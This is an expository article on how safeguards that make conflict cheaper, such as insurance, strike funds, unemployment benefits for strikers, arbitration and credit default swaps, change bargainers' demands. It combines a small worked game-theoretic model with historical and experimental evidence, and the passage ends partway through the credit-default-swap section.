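# Moral hazard in bargaining when a safeguard makes conflict less costly

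## How cheaper conflict changes what bargainers demand

Moral hazard occurs when someone takes more risk because they expect somebody else to bear part of the loss. The term comes from insurance, where the usual worry is that a householder with a fire policy will take less care to prevent fires. A similar problem can arise in bargaining. When two parties want different shares of the same thing (a wage bill, a strip of territory, the assets of a failing company), both usually stand to lose if talks collapse, and fear of that loss restrains their demands. A union with a strike fund, a lender with cover against default, or a small state with a strong ally has less to lose, so it may demand more.

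A demand is the share, or the terms, that a party insists on. Demands are incompatible when no settlement can satisfy them all, and the result is conflict, such as a strike, a default, a war or an executed threat. A party's disagreement payoff is what it gets if bargaining fails. *Causes of War* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2024), a survey of the economic theory of armed conflict, describes the simplest version of this situation, a game that goes back to the mathematician John Nash. Two players each name a share of a prize of size one. They get the shares they named if these add up to one or less, and otherwise there is war.

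A safeguard is any mechanism that makes a breakdown of bargaining less harmful to one or more parties. If the parties' demands stayed the same, a safeguard would be a Pareto improvement, meaning a change that leaves no party worse off and at least one better off, because the same quarrels would do less damage. But if one party demands more because it has less to fear, quarrels may become more frequent, or the other party may settle for less than before.

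### Moral hazard and its remedies in insurance

The modern economics of moral hazard begins with Kenneth Arrow's 1963 article *Uncertainty and the Welfare Economics of Medical Care*. Insurance works best when policyholders have no control over the insured event, but in practice they always have some. A house fire is mostly bad luck, yet carelessness makes it more likely, and arson is the extreme case. Medical bills depend on the illness, but also on the choice of doctor and how freely that doctor prescribes. Arrow noted two checks on moral hazard. One is coinsurance, under which the patient pays a fraction of each bill. The other is the physician, who acts as a controlling agent for the insurer by certifying that treatment is necessary. This check is far from perfect, because a physician may find it convenient or pleasing to the patient to prescribe more. Arrow still called the welfare case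 for insurance "overwhelming" and treated moral hazard as a practical limit on its use.

Arrow had asked why the market failed to provide complete coverage, which he took to be optimal. Mark Pauly replied in 1968 with a short comment in the *American Economic Review*. According to *The Economics of Moral Hazard*, a retrospective from Penn LDI, the University of Pennsylvania's health-economics institute, Pauly's central point was that full coverage may not be optimal.

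Partial coverage leaves the insured person with a reason to take care. The second standard remedy is observation, which Holmstrom (1979) modelled in *Moral hazard and observability*. In his model, an agent privately chooses how much effort to make, and a principal sees only the outcome, which also depends on chance. If the principal could see the effort too, a contract could penalise slackness directly and the two could share the remaining risk optimally. Since the principal cannot, the contract has to make the agent's pay depend on luck as well as effort, which exposes a risk-averse agent to more risk and still leaves effort too low. In one example, a repairman's effort determines a machine's expected running time before it breaks down. The best contract based on running time alone produces half the effort that the best contract would if effort were observable. Holmstrom proved that any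 further information about the agent's action, however imperfect, can make both sides better off. He also showed that where care reduces the chance of an accident, the best insurance policy includes a deductible, an initial part of the loss that the insured person always pays.

Economists use "moral hazard" in a wider and a narrower sense. In *Moral Hazard and Optimal Commodity Taxation*, Arnott and Stiglitz apply it whenever insurance, explicit or implicit, affects the probability of the insured event. In another paper, they apply it to cases where nobody can perfectly monitor what the insured do to avoid accidents. Shavell (1979), in *On Moral Hazard and Insurance*, analysed both the case where the insurer observes care and the case where it does not.

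The counterpart hears a party's demand, and often the insurer does too, but neither can see what that party would have demanded without the safeguard. A union that asks for eight per cent with a full strike fund might have asked for the same with an empty one. Observation in Holmstrom's sense therefore helps less than it seems to, unless there is a reliable record of how the party bargained before it had the safeguard.

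Bargaining also differs from fire insurance in who bears the loss. A fire insurer pays for the householder's carelessness and can recover the money through the premium. When a safeguard makes a bargainer more aggressive, part of the damage falls on the counterpart, who never agreed to the arrangement. Scholars of military intervention dispute whether such behaviour should be called "moral hazard", but the incentive can be described without settling that question.

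### The trade-off between a larger share and a higher risk

Political scientists have studied this incentive most closely in the case of war. In his 1995 article *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon asked why governments fight when two that foresee the likely result should be able to agree on something close to it and save the expense. His example is a division of $100 between two parties, each of whom can pay $20 to fight for the whole sum with an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth $30 to each, so both do better under any split that gives each more than $30. These splits form the bargaining range, whose width equals the two sides' combined costs. If fighting cost each side only $5, it would be worth $45 to each, and the range would shrink from $40 to $10.

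A narrower bargaining range does not by itself cause war. Suppose state A can present state B with a new division that B must either accept or go to war to reverse, and A knows exactly how much a war would cost B. A then demands the most that B will accept without fighting, so war never happens. A's own costs do not affect the size of its demand. If B becomes better protected, war would cost it less, so A lowers its demand to match.

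Private information changes the result because A, unsure of B's costs, cannot tell how much B will accept. In Fearon's words, "The larger the grab, the greater the risk of war", though a larger grab also leaves A better off if B gives way. Powell (2006) calls this a risk-return trade-off, and Baliga and Sjöström call it a risk-reward trade-off. A's own costs now matter a great deal, since A bears them if it demands too much and war follows. Fearon proved in an appendix that, for a broad class of beliefs about B's costs, A has a single best demand, which carries some risk of war whenever A's own costs are small enough. His formula also implies that reducing A's costs of war never lowers that demand and usually raises it, which is the simplest form of moral hazard in bargaining.

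Fearon argues that B cannot credibly tell A what it would fight over, because B has the same incentive to sound determined whether or not it is. A therefore learns nothing from the announcement and makes the demand it would have made anyway. His example is the crisis of July 1914. Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador on 21 July that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia, but three days earlier the German secretary of state, Jagow, had already told his ambassador in London to expect "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Costly signals, such as mobilising troops, are easier to believe, but they carry a risk of war themselves.

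### A small model

The following model is a constructed illustration. It takes Fearon's take-it-or-leave-it game and fills in round numbers, and it describes no actual dispute.

Two parties divide a pie of size 1. The proposer makes one demand, which the responder accepts or refuses. Refusal leads to conflict, which each side is equally likely to win, so conflict is worth 0.5 to each before costs. Conflict costs the proposer k and the responder c, leaving them with 0.5 − k and 0.5 − c. The responder knows c, but the proposer knows only that it is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and some maximum C.

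Write the demand as 0.5 + d, where d is what the proposer asks for beyond an equal split. Accepting gives the responder 0.5 − d, so it refuses whenever its cost of conflict is smaller than d. The chance of that is d/C. The proposer's expected payoff is therefore

(1 − d/C) × (0.5 + d) + (d/C) × (0.5 − k) = 0.5 + d − d(d + k)/C.

If the proposer asks for slightly more, it gains a little from every responder that still accepts, but a few more responders refuse. On each of those it loses d + k, the extra share it would have had plus its cost of conflict. The gain and the loss balance at d = (C − k)/2, so the best demand is 0.5 + (C − k)/2 and the chance of conflict is (1 − k/C)/2. If k is at least C, the proposer asks for an equal split and conflict never occurs. A fall in k raises the demand because a refusal harms the proposer less, whereas a fall in C lowers it because the responder is more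 likely to refuse.

Now let C be 0.4 and k be 0.2, so that the proposer's cost equals the responder's average cost. The table compares bargaining without a safeguard to four ways a safeguard might work.

| Situation | Demand | Chance of conflict | Payoffs (proposer, responder) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 0.60 | 25% | (0.525, 0.4125) |
| Insurance covers the proposer's whole cost, and nothing of the responder's | 0.70 | 50% | (0.600, 0.350) |
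| Both sides' costs halve, and both adjust freely | 0.55 | 25% | (0.5125, 0.45625) |
| Both sides' costs halve, and both bargain as before | 0.60 | 25% | (0.550, 0.41875) |
| Both sides' costs halve, and only the proposer adjusts | 0.65 | 37.5% | (0.55625, 0.392) |

Without a safeguard the two payoffs add up to 0.9375. The missing 0.0625 is the expected waste from conflict.

### When only one side has cover

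When the proposer is fully insured, its demand rises from 0.60 to 0.70 and the chance of conflict doubles, which is the textbook result. This hurts the responder, which concedes more when it accepts and has to fight more often.

Without insurance, the proposer ended up in conflict a quarter of the time, so an insurer that relied on past experience would charge 0.05 (a quarter of 0.2). It would then pay out 0.10 on average, because the insured proposer ends up in conflict twice as often. A premium of 0.10 would cover the payouts but exceed the 0.075 that the proposer gains from the policy, so a proposer that cares only about its average payoff would not buy it. In this model, the proposer would buy full cover only if somebody underpriced or subsidised it, or if the proposer disliked risk enough to pay extra.

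The standard remedies for moral hazard in fire and health insurance work much the same way here. An insurer that covered only half of the proposer's cost would hold the demand to 0.65 and the chance of conflict to 37.5%. An insurer that could observe the demand might do better by refusing to pay after any demand above 0.60. The proposer would then demand exactly 0.60, and conflict would be no more frequent than without insurance. To set that limit, the insurer must know what the proposer would have demanded without insurance, which is much harder to know in a real negotiation than in a model.

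Protecting the responder has the opposite effect from protecting the proposer. If a safeguard halves the responder's conflict costs and leaves the proposer's unchanged, half of all possible responders would refuse a demand of 0.60, up from a quarter. The proposer's best reply is then to reduce the demand to an equal split. Conflict disappears, each side gets 0.5, and the safeguard never pays out. Knowing that a party is insured is therefore a poor guide to whether it will cause trouble, because protection that emboldens a proposer can deter demands when the responder has it instead.

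### When both sides' costs fall

Most proposed safeguards are meant to make conflict less costly for both parties. If both sides' costs halve and both adjust freely, the chance of conflict stays at 25%, because it depends on the ratio of k to C, which is unchanged. Each conflict wastes half as much, but the proposer is worse off. The responder has less to lose from conflict, so the proposer has to lower its demand to 0.55, and its expected payoff falls from 0.525 to 0.5125.

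Under the wider of Arnott and Stiglitz's definitions, there is no moral hazard here, because the probability of the insured event is unchanged. The safeguard shifts bargaining power to the responder by reducing the fear of conflict from which the proposer had partly profited. If the safeguard needs the proposer's consent, the proposer will veto it, even though the two parties together would gain 0.03125. The responder, who gains 0.04375, could secure that consent by paying the proposer more than the 0.0125 the proposer loses. But bargainers often have no way to make such a payment, or would have to bargain over it too.

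Both sides gain if the costs of conflict halve while each keeps bargaining as though they had not. The proposer still asks for 0.60, and the responder refuses in the same cases as before. A responder that accepts still gets 0.40, and one that refuses loses half as much in the fight, so neither side's position weakens. In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni applies the same idea to AI systems that bargain on people's behalf, arguing that suitable changes to how they bargain can reduce the costs of conflict without shifting bargaining power.

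When conflict becomes less costly, both sides have an incentive to change their strategies. A responder whose cost of conflict falls from 0.12 to 0.06 would still accept a share of 0.40 under its old rule, even though a fight would now be worth 0.44 to it. If the responder keeps to that rule, the proposer's best demand with halved costs is 0.65.

If the proposer makes the larger demand and the responder does not adjust, the chance of conflict rises to 37.5% and the responder's average payoff drops to 0.392. That is below the 0.4125 it had with no safeguard, even though the safeguard reduces both sides' losses from conflict. The proposer gains only about 0.006 from the larger demand, while the responder loses about 0.027.

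### Refusal as a check

A responder that foresees the higher demand should reject the safeguard. Both sides would then return to their original position, and the proposer would get 0.525 instead of the 0.55 it could have had by leaving its demand unchanged. The threat of refusal therefore gives the proposer a reason to limit its demand, though it can still raise it somewhat. In the model, the responder is better off with the safeguard until the demand reaches about 0.61, and worse off beyond that point.

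The check works only if the responder can veto the safeguard, which it cannot do when the proposer buys a policy from an outside insurer. The responder must also either anticipate the higher demand or be able to withdraw from the safeguard after the proposer makes that demand.

The payoffs in the table are averages over the responder's possible costs, so they suit a responder that decides about the safeguard before learning its own cost. A responder that already knows its cost may judge the safeguard differently. When only the proposer adjusts, responders with an original cost below 0.15 gain, because they were ready or nearly ready to fight and fighting is now less costly. Those with an original cost above 0.15 just concede another 0.05. If they refused the safeguard at that stage, they would reveal to the proposer that they have a lot to lose from conflict, which they would prefer to hide.

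### What the model leaves out

The model has one demand and one reply, but many real bargainers meet again. A responder that expects further demands may refuse an offer it would otherwise accept, to look tough next time. Fearon notes that his result on empty announcements changes when similar encounters recur often enough to support a reputation. A safeguard would presumably make a reputation for toughness easier to acquire, which could discourage demands or lead to more fights, and the model does not determine which.

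The risk of conflict also depends on the bargaining procedure. In the model, the proposer runs this risk because only it can make an offer. If a mediator proposed an equal split instead, every responder would accept, whatever its costs, and there would be no conflict to insure against. Baliga and Sjöström show that a peaceful procedure of this kind always exists when the parties agree on their relative strength and are uncertain only about each other's costs. The proposer might still resist mediation, because it gets 0.50 from an equal split and 0.525 from its risky demand.

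In another game from the same survey, lowering the cost of war makes war less likely. Both sides can try to commit themselves to a demand, for instance by occupying disputed ground, and each attempt may or may not succeed. Each side knows its own cost of making the attempt but not the other's. If only one side succeeds, the other backs down; if both succeed, they fight. A more costly war makes the attempt more tempting, because the other side will concede more to avoid fighting. If an attempt succeeds half the time, its cost lies anywhere between 0 and 0.2, and war costs each side 0.2, the survey's formula has each side making the attempt 40% of the time, with a 4% chance of war. Halving the cost of war reduces the attempts to 22% and the chance of war to about 1.2%. A safeguard that covers both sides would therefore make attempts and war less likely in this game, because each side would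 gain less from a successful commitment.

Lowering the cost of war can again make peace harder to reach when the hidden information concerns strength. Suppose that one side is equally likely to be strong, with a 70% chance of winning a war, or weak, with a 40% chance, and that only that side knows which it is. A strong party will reject a small share, and a weak one would like to pass for strong. One way to keep the peace is to always give this party the share a strong one would accept, but the other side will agree only if war is costly enough that it would rather concede that share than fight. With these numbers, Baliga and Sjöström's theorem allows a peaceful settlement when the two sides' costs of war add up to 0.2. If a safeguard cuts the total to 0.1, no bargaining procedure can bring the chance of war below 25%.

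## Strike insurance and arbitration in labour disputes

During a strike the employer loses sales and the workers lose wages. Strike insurance pays part of one side's losses. In arbitration, an outsider with the power to impose terms settles the dispute, so both sides avoid the strike.

### The airlines' Mutual Aid Pact

Airlines suffer badly from strikes because they cannot store what they sell. Passengers book with another carrier, and the struck carrier never recovers their fares. *Airline Experience under the Railway Labor Act* (Cimini, 1971), a bulletin of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, reports that unions could also "whipsaw" the industry by striking one carrier at a time, and that the wages one airline conceded usually affected what the others had to pay.

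In October 1958 the International Association of Machinists shut down Capital Airlines over a demand for an extra 42 cents an hour, and threatened to strike TWA and Eastern. Six carriers (American, Capital, Eastern, Pan American, TWA and United) responded with the Mutual Aid Pact, which Time magazine described as the first of its kind in American industry. If a strike closed one member, the others would add flights for its passengers and give it the resulting revenue, minus operating expenses. These transfers were called windfall payments.

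At first the Pact covered only strikes that were unlawful or in which the union demanded more than a presidential Emergency Board had recommended. Under the Railway Labor Act, which also governs airlines, the president can appoint such a board to investigate and propose terms when a strike threatens to disrupt interstate commerce. The board's proposal gave the Pact an outside standard of what was reasonable, which an insurer of bargainers usually lacks. An airline that refused to concede even what the board recommended could not claim payment from the other members.

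In March 1960 the members relaxed this condition and extended cover to strikes in which the president had appointed no board, provided that the airline had followed the procedures of the Railway Labor Act. That made membership attractive to smaller carriers, whose strikes seldom warranted a board, and Braniff, Continental, National and Northwest joined within weeks. An airline that rejected a board's terms still forfeited its payments. But without a board, nobody outside the dispute judged whether the airline's position was reasonable.

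The payments also grew. In 1962 the members guaranteed a struck carrier 25% of its normal operating expenses for the operations the strike had closed. If windfall payments fell short, the other members made up the difference with "supplemental" payments, each contributing up to 0.5% of its previous year's revenue. In 1969 they raised the guarantee to 50% at the start of a strike, falling to 35% after four weeks, and doubled each member's contribution limit to 1%.

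Under these terms a strike could cost an airline very little. *Labor Policy and the Airlines' Mutual Aid Pact*, a 1975 note in the *Washington University Law Quarterly*, gives figures that the pilots' union took from a government examiner's decision. National Airlines flew nothing for four months and still reported net income of $810,000. Northwest kept 29% of its operations going through a five-month strike and made $17.9 million before tax. TWA lost $879,000 during a two-day strike, but estimated that it would have lost $1,687,000 without one. By these figures TWA had too much cover, because the strike left it better off than normal operations would have.

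The money came from the other airlines. United, the largest contributor, had working capital of $17.5 million at the end of 1970 and estimated that it would have had $47.2 million without the Pact. Unlike a fire insurer, which would want its clients to take more care if it paid out on this scale, the airlines had mixed motives, because a carrier that gave in to a union made it harder for the others to refuse the same terms. They may therefore have been willing to pay for a rival to hold out. The Air Line Pilots Association took this view in its *Legislative and Political Report*, which calls the Pact a way for airlines to keep wages low throughout the industry.

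In April 1960 seven unions formed an association to oppose the Pact and make their contracts expire on the same date. Common expiry dates would have let them strike many airlines together, leaving few Pact members flying to earn windfalls for the rest. The association was inactive by November because its members could not agree, but in July 1966 the Machinists achieved something similar by themselves when they struck four Pact members and National at once for 43 days. Unions also insured one another. Cimini records that the Teamsters lent the flight engineers' union $100,000 to continue a strike against United in the 1950s, and later gave it another $200,000 for a strike against Eastern.

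### Longer strikes but similar wages

In the simple model of the previous section, covering one party's losses always shifts the terms in its favour. Conflict becomes more frequent if the insured party makes the demand, and less frequent if it decides whether to accept. The Pact should therefore have held wages down, but it could have made strikes either more or less frequent.

Unterberger and Koziara (1980), in *The Demise of Airline Strike Insurance*, examined the member airlines' payments and strike records throughout the Pact's existence, from 1958 to 1978. They concluded that it seemed to have produced "escalated costs and benefits and longer strikes, but little else". Crémieux (1996), in *Does strike insurance matter?*, found that the Pact had no significant effect on the earnings of flight attendants or mechanics. Pilots earned about 3% less, but this effect was barely statistically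 significant. If the airlines held out longer in the hope of cheaper contracts, they saved little on pay.

The finding about longer strikes calls for some caution because airlines were free to join and leave the Pact. National left in 1961 and rejoined in late 1969, after the members had agreed to raise the payments and before its four-month strike. Generous cover may have made National less willing to settle, or National may have rejoined because it expected a strike. Insurers call the second possibility adverse selection, and it would produce a link between insurance and long strikes even if insurance changed no airline's behaviour. Northwest, which joined in 1960, raises the same question. Time reported that strikes had shut it down about one day in ten since then, and that no airline had gained more from the Pact.

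Some contemporaries doubted that the Pact had any effect. A hearing examiner for the Civil Aeronautics Board, the federal agency that regulated the airlines, found no substantial evidence that it had materially changed collective bargaining. Cimini repeats several reasons for doubt: some large carriers stayed outside the Pact for years, payments did not cover a struck airline's actual losses, and a union could still win a new concession from a carrier that did not much mind granting it. The covered strikes he lists lasted from one day to 82 days, the longest being the flight engineers' strike that closed Eastern in 1962. His list ends in August 1969, just before the payments doubled, so it provides no evidence about the effect of the larger payments.

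The unions sued, but in 1974 a federal appeals court upheld the Board's approval of the 1969 terms, including its finding that the Pact would probably not seriously affect carriers' willingness to prolong strikes. The *Law Quarterly* note objected that the court had ignored the practical effect of paying profits to a struck company, and that the Board had accepted the airlines' figures without checking them. It contrasted the Pact with a railroad strike insurance plan that a federal appeals court had upheld in 1963. That plan paid only fixed costs. It covered only strikes that were illegal or that pressed demands contrary to a board's recommendations, an outside standard of reasonableness that the airlines had relaxed in 1960. It also stopped paying if half the member railroads were on strike at once.

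The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 ended the airlines' agreement and set conditions for any successor. Under the U.S. Code's current *Labor-Management Provisions*, an agreement may pay a struck airline no more than 60% of its direct operating expenses, for no more than eight weeks, and nothing for losses in the first 30 days of a strike. The dispute must go to binding arbitration if the strikers ask for it.

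The 60% limit works as coinsurance and the 30 days as a deductible. Only five of the fifteen stoppages on Cimini's list lasted longer than 30 days, so the other ten would have drawn no payment under the new rule. The arbitration clause protects the other side, which a fire policy has no need to do. An airline cannot use its benefits to outlast a union that can end the strike at any time by calling in an arbitrator.

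### Unemployment benefits for strikers

Governments can insure the workers instead. In 1984, twenty-seven US states paid unemployment benefits to strikers whose employer kept operating at or near its normal level. This is an odd form of insurance, because it pays strikers only if their strike has little effect on the business. New York and Rhode Island went further and paid strikers after a waiting period whether or not the employer was still operating.

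Hutchens, Lipsky and Stern (1989), in *Strikers and Subsidies*, studied these differences between states and found evidence linking unemployment insurance payments to strike activity, as one would expect if benefits make workers more willing to strike. The link is hard to interpret, though, because a state with strong unions may have both more strikes and more generous laws.

The effect of strike benefits depends on who funds them as well as on their size. Suppose a striker receives $300 a week. If the money comes from a fund to which all employers contribute, the combined cost of the strike to the two sides falls by $300 a week, which other firms pay. If the struck employer's own payroll tax later rises by the same amount, the combined cost is unchanged. The range of settlements that both sides prefer to a strike is then as wide as before but more favourable to the workers, who could win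 better pay without any increase in strikes. American unemployment insurance lies between these cases because a firm's taxes rise when its former workers draw benefits, but usually by less than the full amount of those benefits.

Interest in paying unemployment benefits to strikers has revived. The Economic Policy Institute's *Extending unemployment insurance to striking workers would cost little* lists the bills that state legislatures considered between 2018 and 2024. Most had waiting periods of one week to 30 days. California's legislature passed a bill with a 14-day wait in 2023, but the governor vetoed it. Connecticut's senate rejected a similar bill. Oregon and Washington then passed laws that took effect on 1 January 2026. Oregon pays strikers after two weeks, for up to ten weeks. Washington pays them after two to three weeks, for up to six weeks.

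A waiting period works like the 30 days in the airline law. Workers who expect a short strike have as much to lose as before, and only those who expect a long one can expect to receive benefits. The limits of ten and six weeks keep a union from using the benefits to hold out indefinitely.

The Economic Policy Institute, which supports these laws, argues that they encourage fair negotiations. The model gives some support to this view, since an employer has reason to make a better offer if it knows its workers can afford to refuse a poor one. But the older American evidence points towards more strikes. Nine months of experience in Oregon and Washington cannot settle the question, because union contracts typically last several years and most of those now in force predate the new laws.

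### Arbitration and the chilling effect

Arbitration has long been a common way to settle wage disputes in the American public sector. In conventional arbitration, the two sides first try to agree. If they fail, an arbitrator hears both and imposes whatever terms seem fair, which avoids a strike. But Bolton and Katok (1998), in *Reinterpreting Arbitration's Narcotic Effect*, cite substantial field evidence that bargainers are less likely to settle by themselves when they can fall back on arbitration.

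One of two explanations for this is that disagreement has become less costly. In their 1979 article *Interest Arbitration, Outcomes, and the Incentive to Bargain*, Henry Farber and Harry Katz worked out what remains of the cost. Neither side knows what the arbitrator will decide, and most people would give something up to avoid a gamble. Suppose a union and an employer both expect an award of a 5% pay rise, but think it could be anything from 2% to 8%. To avoid that risk, the union might accept a guaranteed 4.5% and the employer might pay a guaranteed 5.5%. Both then prefer any figure between 4.5% and 5.5% to arbitration.

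That range exists only because the parties are uncertain what the arbitrator will award. If both sides were sure the award would be 5%, the range would shrink to a single point, and they would lose only fees and time by going to arbitration. A predictable arbitrator therefore gives them little reason to settle. The model also implies that the side that fears risk more will accept worse terms to avoid it.

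The other explanation is that arbitrators may split the difference between the two final positions, which rewards extreme demands and offers. A union that asks for 8% against an offer of 2% would get 5%, but it would get 6% by asking for 10%. The employer has the same reason to lower its offer. Each side also has reason to make no concessions during negotiations, because the arbitrator will start from its last position. This chilling effect can occur even when arbitration is expensive, because it depends on the gain from taking an extreme position.

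It is hard to tell whether arbitrators split the difference. Awards often fall about halfway between the two offers, but Farber pointed out in *Splitting-the-Difference in Interest Arbitration* (1981) that the expected award could be influencing the offers. As *Arbitrator Behavior in Public Sector Wage Disputes* explains the argument, bargainers choose their final positions with the likely award in mind. If both expect 5%, the union might finish at 7% and the employer at 3%. An arbitrator who ignored both offers and awarded 5% on the merits would then appear to split the difference. Bolton and Katok cite two studies of arbitrators' decisions, published in 1984 and 1986, as substantial evidence that arbitrators do not simply compromise between the offers.

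### Final-offer arbitration

Carl Stevens had proposed a remedy for the chilling effect in 1966, before any of this work. In *Is Compulsory Arbitration Compatible with Bargaining?*, he suggested requiring the arbitrator to choose one side's final offer and impose it unchanged. Major League Baseball uses this procedure, known as final-offer arbitration, for players' salaries.

Suppose an arbitrator considers a 5% raise fair and picks whichever offer is closer to it. If the union asks for 9% and the employer offers 3%, the employer wins, because its offer is two points from 5% and the union's is four points away. If the union had asked for 6.5%, it would have won. Under split-the-difference arbitration, the same concession would have lowered the award from 6% to 4.75%. If both sides knew the arbitrator's view exactly, each would try to get slightly closer to 5% than the other, until both offered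 5% and the dispute was settled.

In reality, the union and the employer do not know what rise the arbitrator considers fair. In the earlier example, it could be anywhere between 2% and 8%, with every figure equally likely. If the employer offers 2%, a union that asks for 8% has an even chance of winning and gets 5% on average. Asking for 7% raises its chance of winning to 58% but lowers the average to about 4.9%, because it gets less when it wins. Asking for 9% also gives about 4.9%. The union's best offer is therefore 8%, and by the same reasoning the employer's is 2%, so the gap between the offers is as wide as the range itself. If the range were only 4% to 6%, the union's best offer would be 6% and the employer's 4%.

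Final-offer arbitration limits how extreme the two sides' offers become but does not make them converge. According to IZA World of Labor, a series of research summaries for policymakers, theorists quickly showed that final offers should diverge, but governments had already adopted the procedure by then.

Final-offer arbitration could still encourage settlement by making arbitration riskier. In the example, a conventional arbitrator who awards the figure that seems fair will differ from 5% by 1.5 points on average, while a final-offer arbitrator choosing between 8% and 2% will always differ from it by three. Bargainers who dislike risk should therefore be keener to avoid final-offer arbitration than conventional arbitration.

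### What happened in the laboratory

This is very hard to test with field data, because places with different procedures also differ in their unions, budgets and laws. Even classifying the procedures is difficult. Bolton and Katok describe a dispute over one prominent study of Canadian public-sector bargaining. Critics argued that the study had misclassified more than 30% of the negotiations, although its main results still held after their corrections. Economists therefore turned to experiments.

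In *An Experimental Comparison of Dispute Rates in Alternative Arbitration Systems* (1990, published in *Econometrica* in 1992), Ashenfelter, Currie and colleagues had pairs of people bargain over how to divide a sum of money. The two could make and change their demands until these matched or time ran out. Some pairs lost the whole sum if they failed to agree, while others went to conventional or final-offer arbitration. The researchers simulated the arbitrator by drawing a "fair" award at random, using the same distribution under both systems so that bargainers faced equal uncertainty about what the arbitrator thought fair.

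Disputes were much rarer when failure to agree meant losing everything. Arbitration could increase disputes by encouraging extreme demands meant to influence the award or by making disagreement less costly, and this result helps to separate the two explanations. In the conventional treatment, the award did not depend on the parties' demands, so the additional disputes must have come from the lower cost of disagreement. The difference in cost was larger than in most real disputes, since a strike seldom destroys everything the parties are bargaining over.

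When the researchers made conventional awards more variable, disputes became less frequent, much as Farber and Katz's theory predicts. But final-offer arbitration produced at least as many disputes as conventional arbitration, possibly because both sides were too optimistic about winning. If the union offers 8%, the employer offers 2%, and each believes it has a 60% chance of winning, the union expects an average award of 5.6% and the employer expects 4.4%. No settlement will then appeal to both sides unless they are strongly averse to risk.

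Later experiments do not all agree. Kritikos, in *The Impact of Compulsory Arbitration on Bargaining Behavior*, found disputes in about 10% of negotiations without arbitration and in a third of those with conventional arbitration. Final-offer arbitration raised disputes only slightly above the level without arbitration, and the share of pairs who divided the money equally doubled to 80%. This is close to what Stevens had hoped for. Dickinson (2004), in *A comparison of conventional, final offer, and combined arbitration for dispute resolution*, reports the opposite ranking, with the fewest disputes under conventional arbitration. Combined arbitration, which mixes the rules of the other two so that final offers should in theory converge, led to the most disputes.

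On the whole, final-offer arbitration has not done what its designers wanted. IZA World of Labor reports mixed field evidence on whether it leads to more voluntary settlements, and most experiments suggest that it does not. Kritikos's results, however, are a reason not to dismiss it altogether.

### Learning to settle

Another worry about arbitration is that bargainers become dependent on it. In 1963 W. Willard Wirtz, then the US secretary of labor, warned that they would turn to it as an "easy and habit forming release" from hard bargaining. Researchers later called this the narcotic effect and tested for it by asking whether parties that had used arbitration before were more likely to use it again. In a 1981 study of police and firefighters, Butler and Ehrenberg found that past use at first made parties more likely to use arbitration again, but in later years made another dispute less likely.

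Bolton and Katok argue that this test overlooks what happens without arbitration. Bargainers who meet repeatedly learn how the other side behaves and develop conventions for dealing with each other. In 1980, Reder and Neumann found fewer disputes between more experienced pairs in American manufacturing, where the alternative to agreement was a strike. Even if disputes decline under arbitration, they may therefore be declining more slowly than they would have without it.

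Bolton and Katok paired students anonymously and had each pair bargain over 100 chips twelve times. In every round, both players proposed a division at the same time. If the proposals did not match, each player saw the other's and chose either to accept it or to insist on their own. If both accepted, a coin toss decided between the proposals, and if both insisted, there was a dispute. Without arbitration, a dispute left both players with nothing. With arbitration, both received the same number of chips, 45 on average and never more than 50, so agreeing to an equal split was never worse than going to the arbitrator and was better on average.

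An illustrative calculation, not part of their results, shows how strongly this fallback can affect the incentive to insist. Suppose each player proposes to keep 52 chips and leave 48. Compared with giving way, insisting gains a player two chips on average if the other gives way. If the other also insists, the player loses 48 chips without arbitration but only three with it. In the equilibrium where neither player can predict what the other will do, each insists 4% of the time without arbitration and 40% of the time with it. The chance that both insist rises from about one in 600 to about one in six. If each proposes to keep 60 and leave 40, arbitration becomes better than accepting the other's proposal, and both players always insist.

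Real players learned to avoid disputes in both versions of the experiment, but they learned more slowly when they could fall back on an arbitrator. Bolton and Katok see this slower learning as the true narcotic effect, in which arbitration weakens players' reasons to learn how to settle without making them permanently incapable of it. They cite similar evidence from police and firefighters in New Jersey, who could call on arbitrators from 1978 to 1987 and increasingly reached agreements without an award.

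### Unemployment benefits and wages in Austria

A better fallback does not always lead people to hold out for more. Jäger, Schoefer, Young and Zweimüller tested this for individual wages in *Wages and the Value of Nonemployment* (2020). In standard models of wage bargaining, the better off a worker would be if unemployed, the more pay they can insist on. Four large reforms in Austria each raised unemployment benefits for some workers but not others. The researchers compared how the two groups' wages changed while the workers were still employed.

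Wages rose by less than one cent for each additional dollar of benefits, and the data ruled out an increase of more than three cents. Under the standard bargaining model, wages should have risen by 24 to 48 cents. The result held even for workers with low wages and a high risk of long unemployment, who should have cared most about benefits. Eligibility rules cannot easily explain the result either, because Austrians who resign can also claim benefits after a four-week wait.

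One explanation is that few employees would quit into unemployment over a pay disagreement, and employers know it. If neither side takes the threat seriously, making it less painful to carry out has no effect. The same would apply to any safeguard against an outcome the parties do not expect.

A strike is a more credible threat than a resignation because strikers stop work together and usually expect to return to their jobs, whereas someone who resigns gives up the job for good and may be easy to replace. Benefits paid during a strike also help the union keep the business closed, and the employer loses revenue every extra day. The Austrian estimate is therefore better evidence about how individuals bargain over pay than about how laws like Oregon's will affect strikes.

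## Credit default swaps and creditors who gain from refusing a deal

A company that cannot repay its debts on time has to bargain with its lenders for a workout, an agreement in which they accept less money, later payment, or shares in place of debt. If they refuse, the company usually goes bankrupt. Campello, Ladika and Matta (2019) explain in *Renegotiation Frictions and Financial Distress Resolution* that distressed firms often seek a workout to avoid the cost of long court battles. That cost varies widely and can reach a fifth of a company's assets, so both sides usually have something to gain from a deal.

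A credit default swap reduces what a lender loses if there is no deal. The buyer of the swap pays a regular premium, and the seller pays out if a named borrower suffers a "credit event", such as bankruptcy or a missed payment. The payout normally equals the face value of the debt minus what the debt is still worth. Suppose a $100 million bond would be worth $40 million in bankruptcy, and the company offers its holder $70 million in a workout. An uninsured holder should accept, but a fully insured one would get $100 million if the company went bankrupt, with $40 million coming from the bond and $60 million from the swap. Many swaps pay nothing after a voluntary workout, so the insured holder would do better to refuse.

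The law professors Henry Hu and Bernard Black called such a lender an "empty creditor". It keeps a creditor's votes and legal rights but no longer loses money if the borrower fails. A lender whose swaps cover more than it has lent may even profit from the failure.

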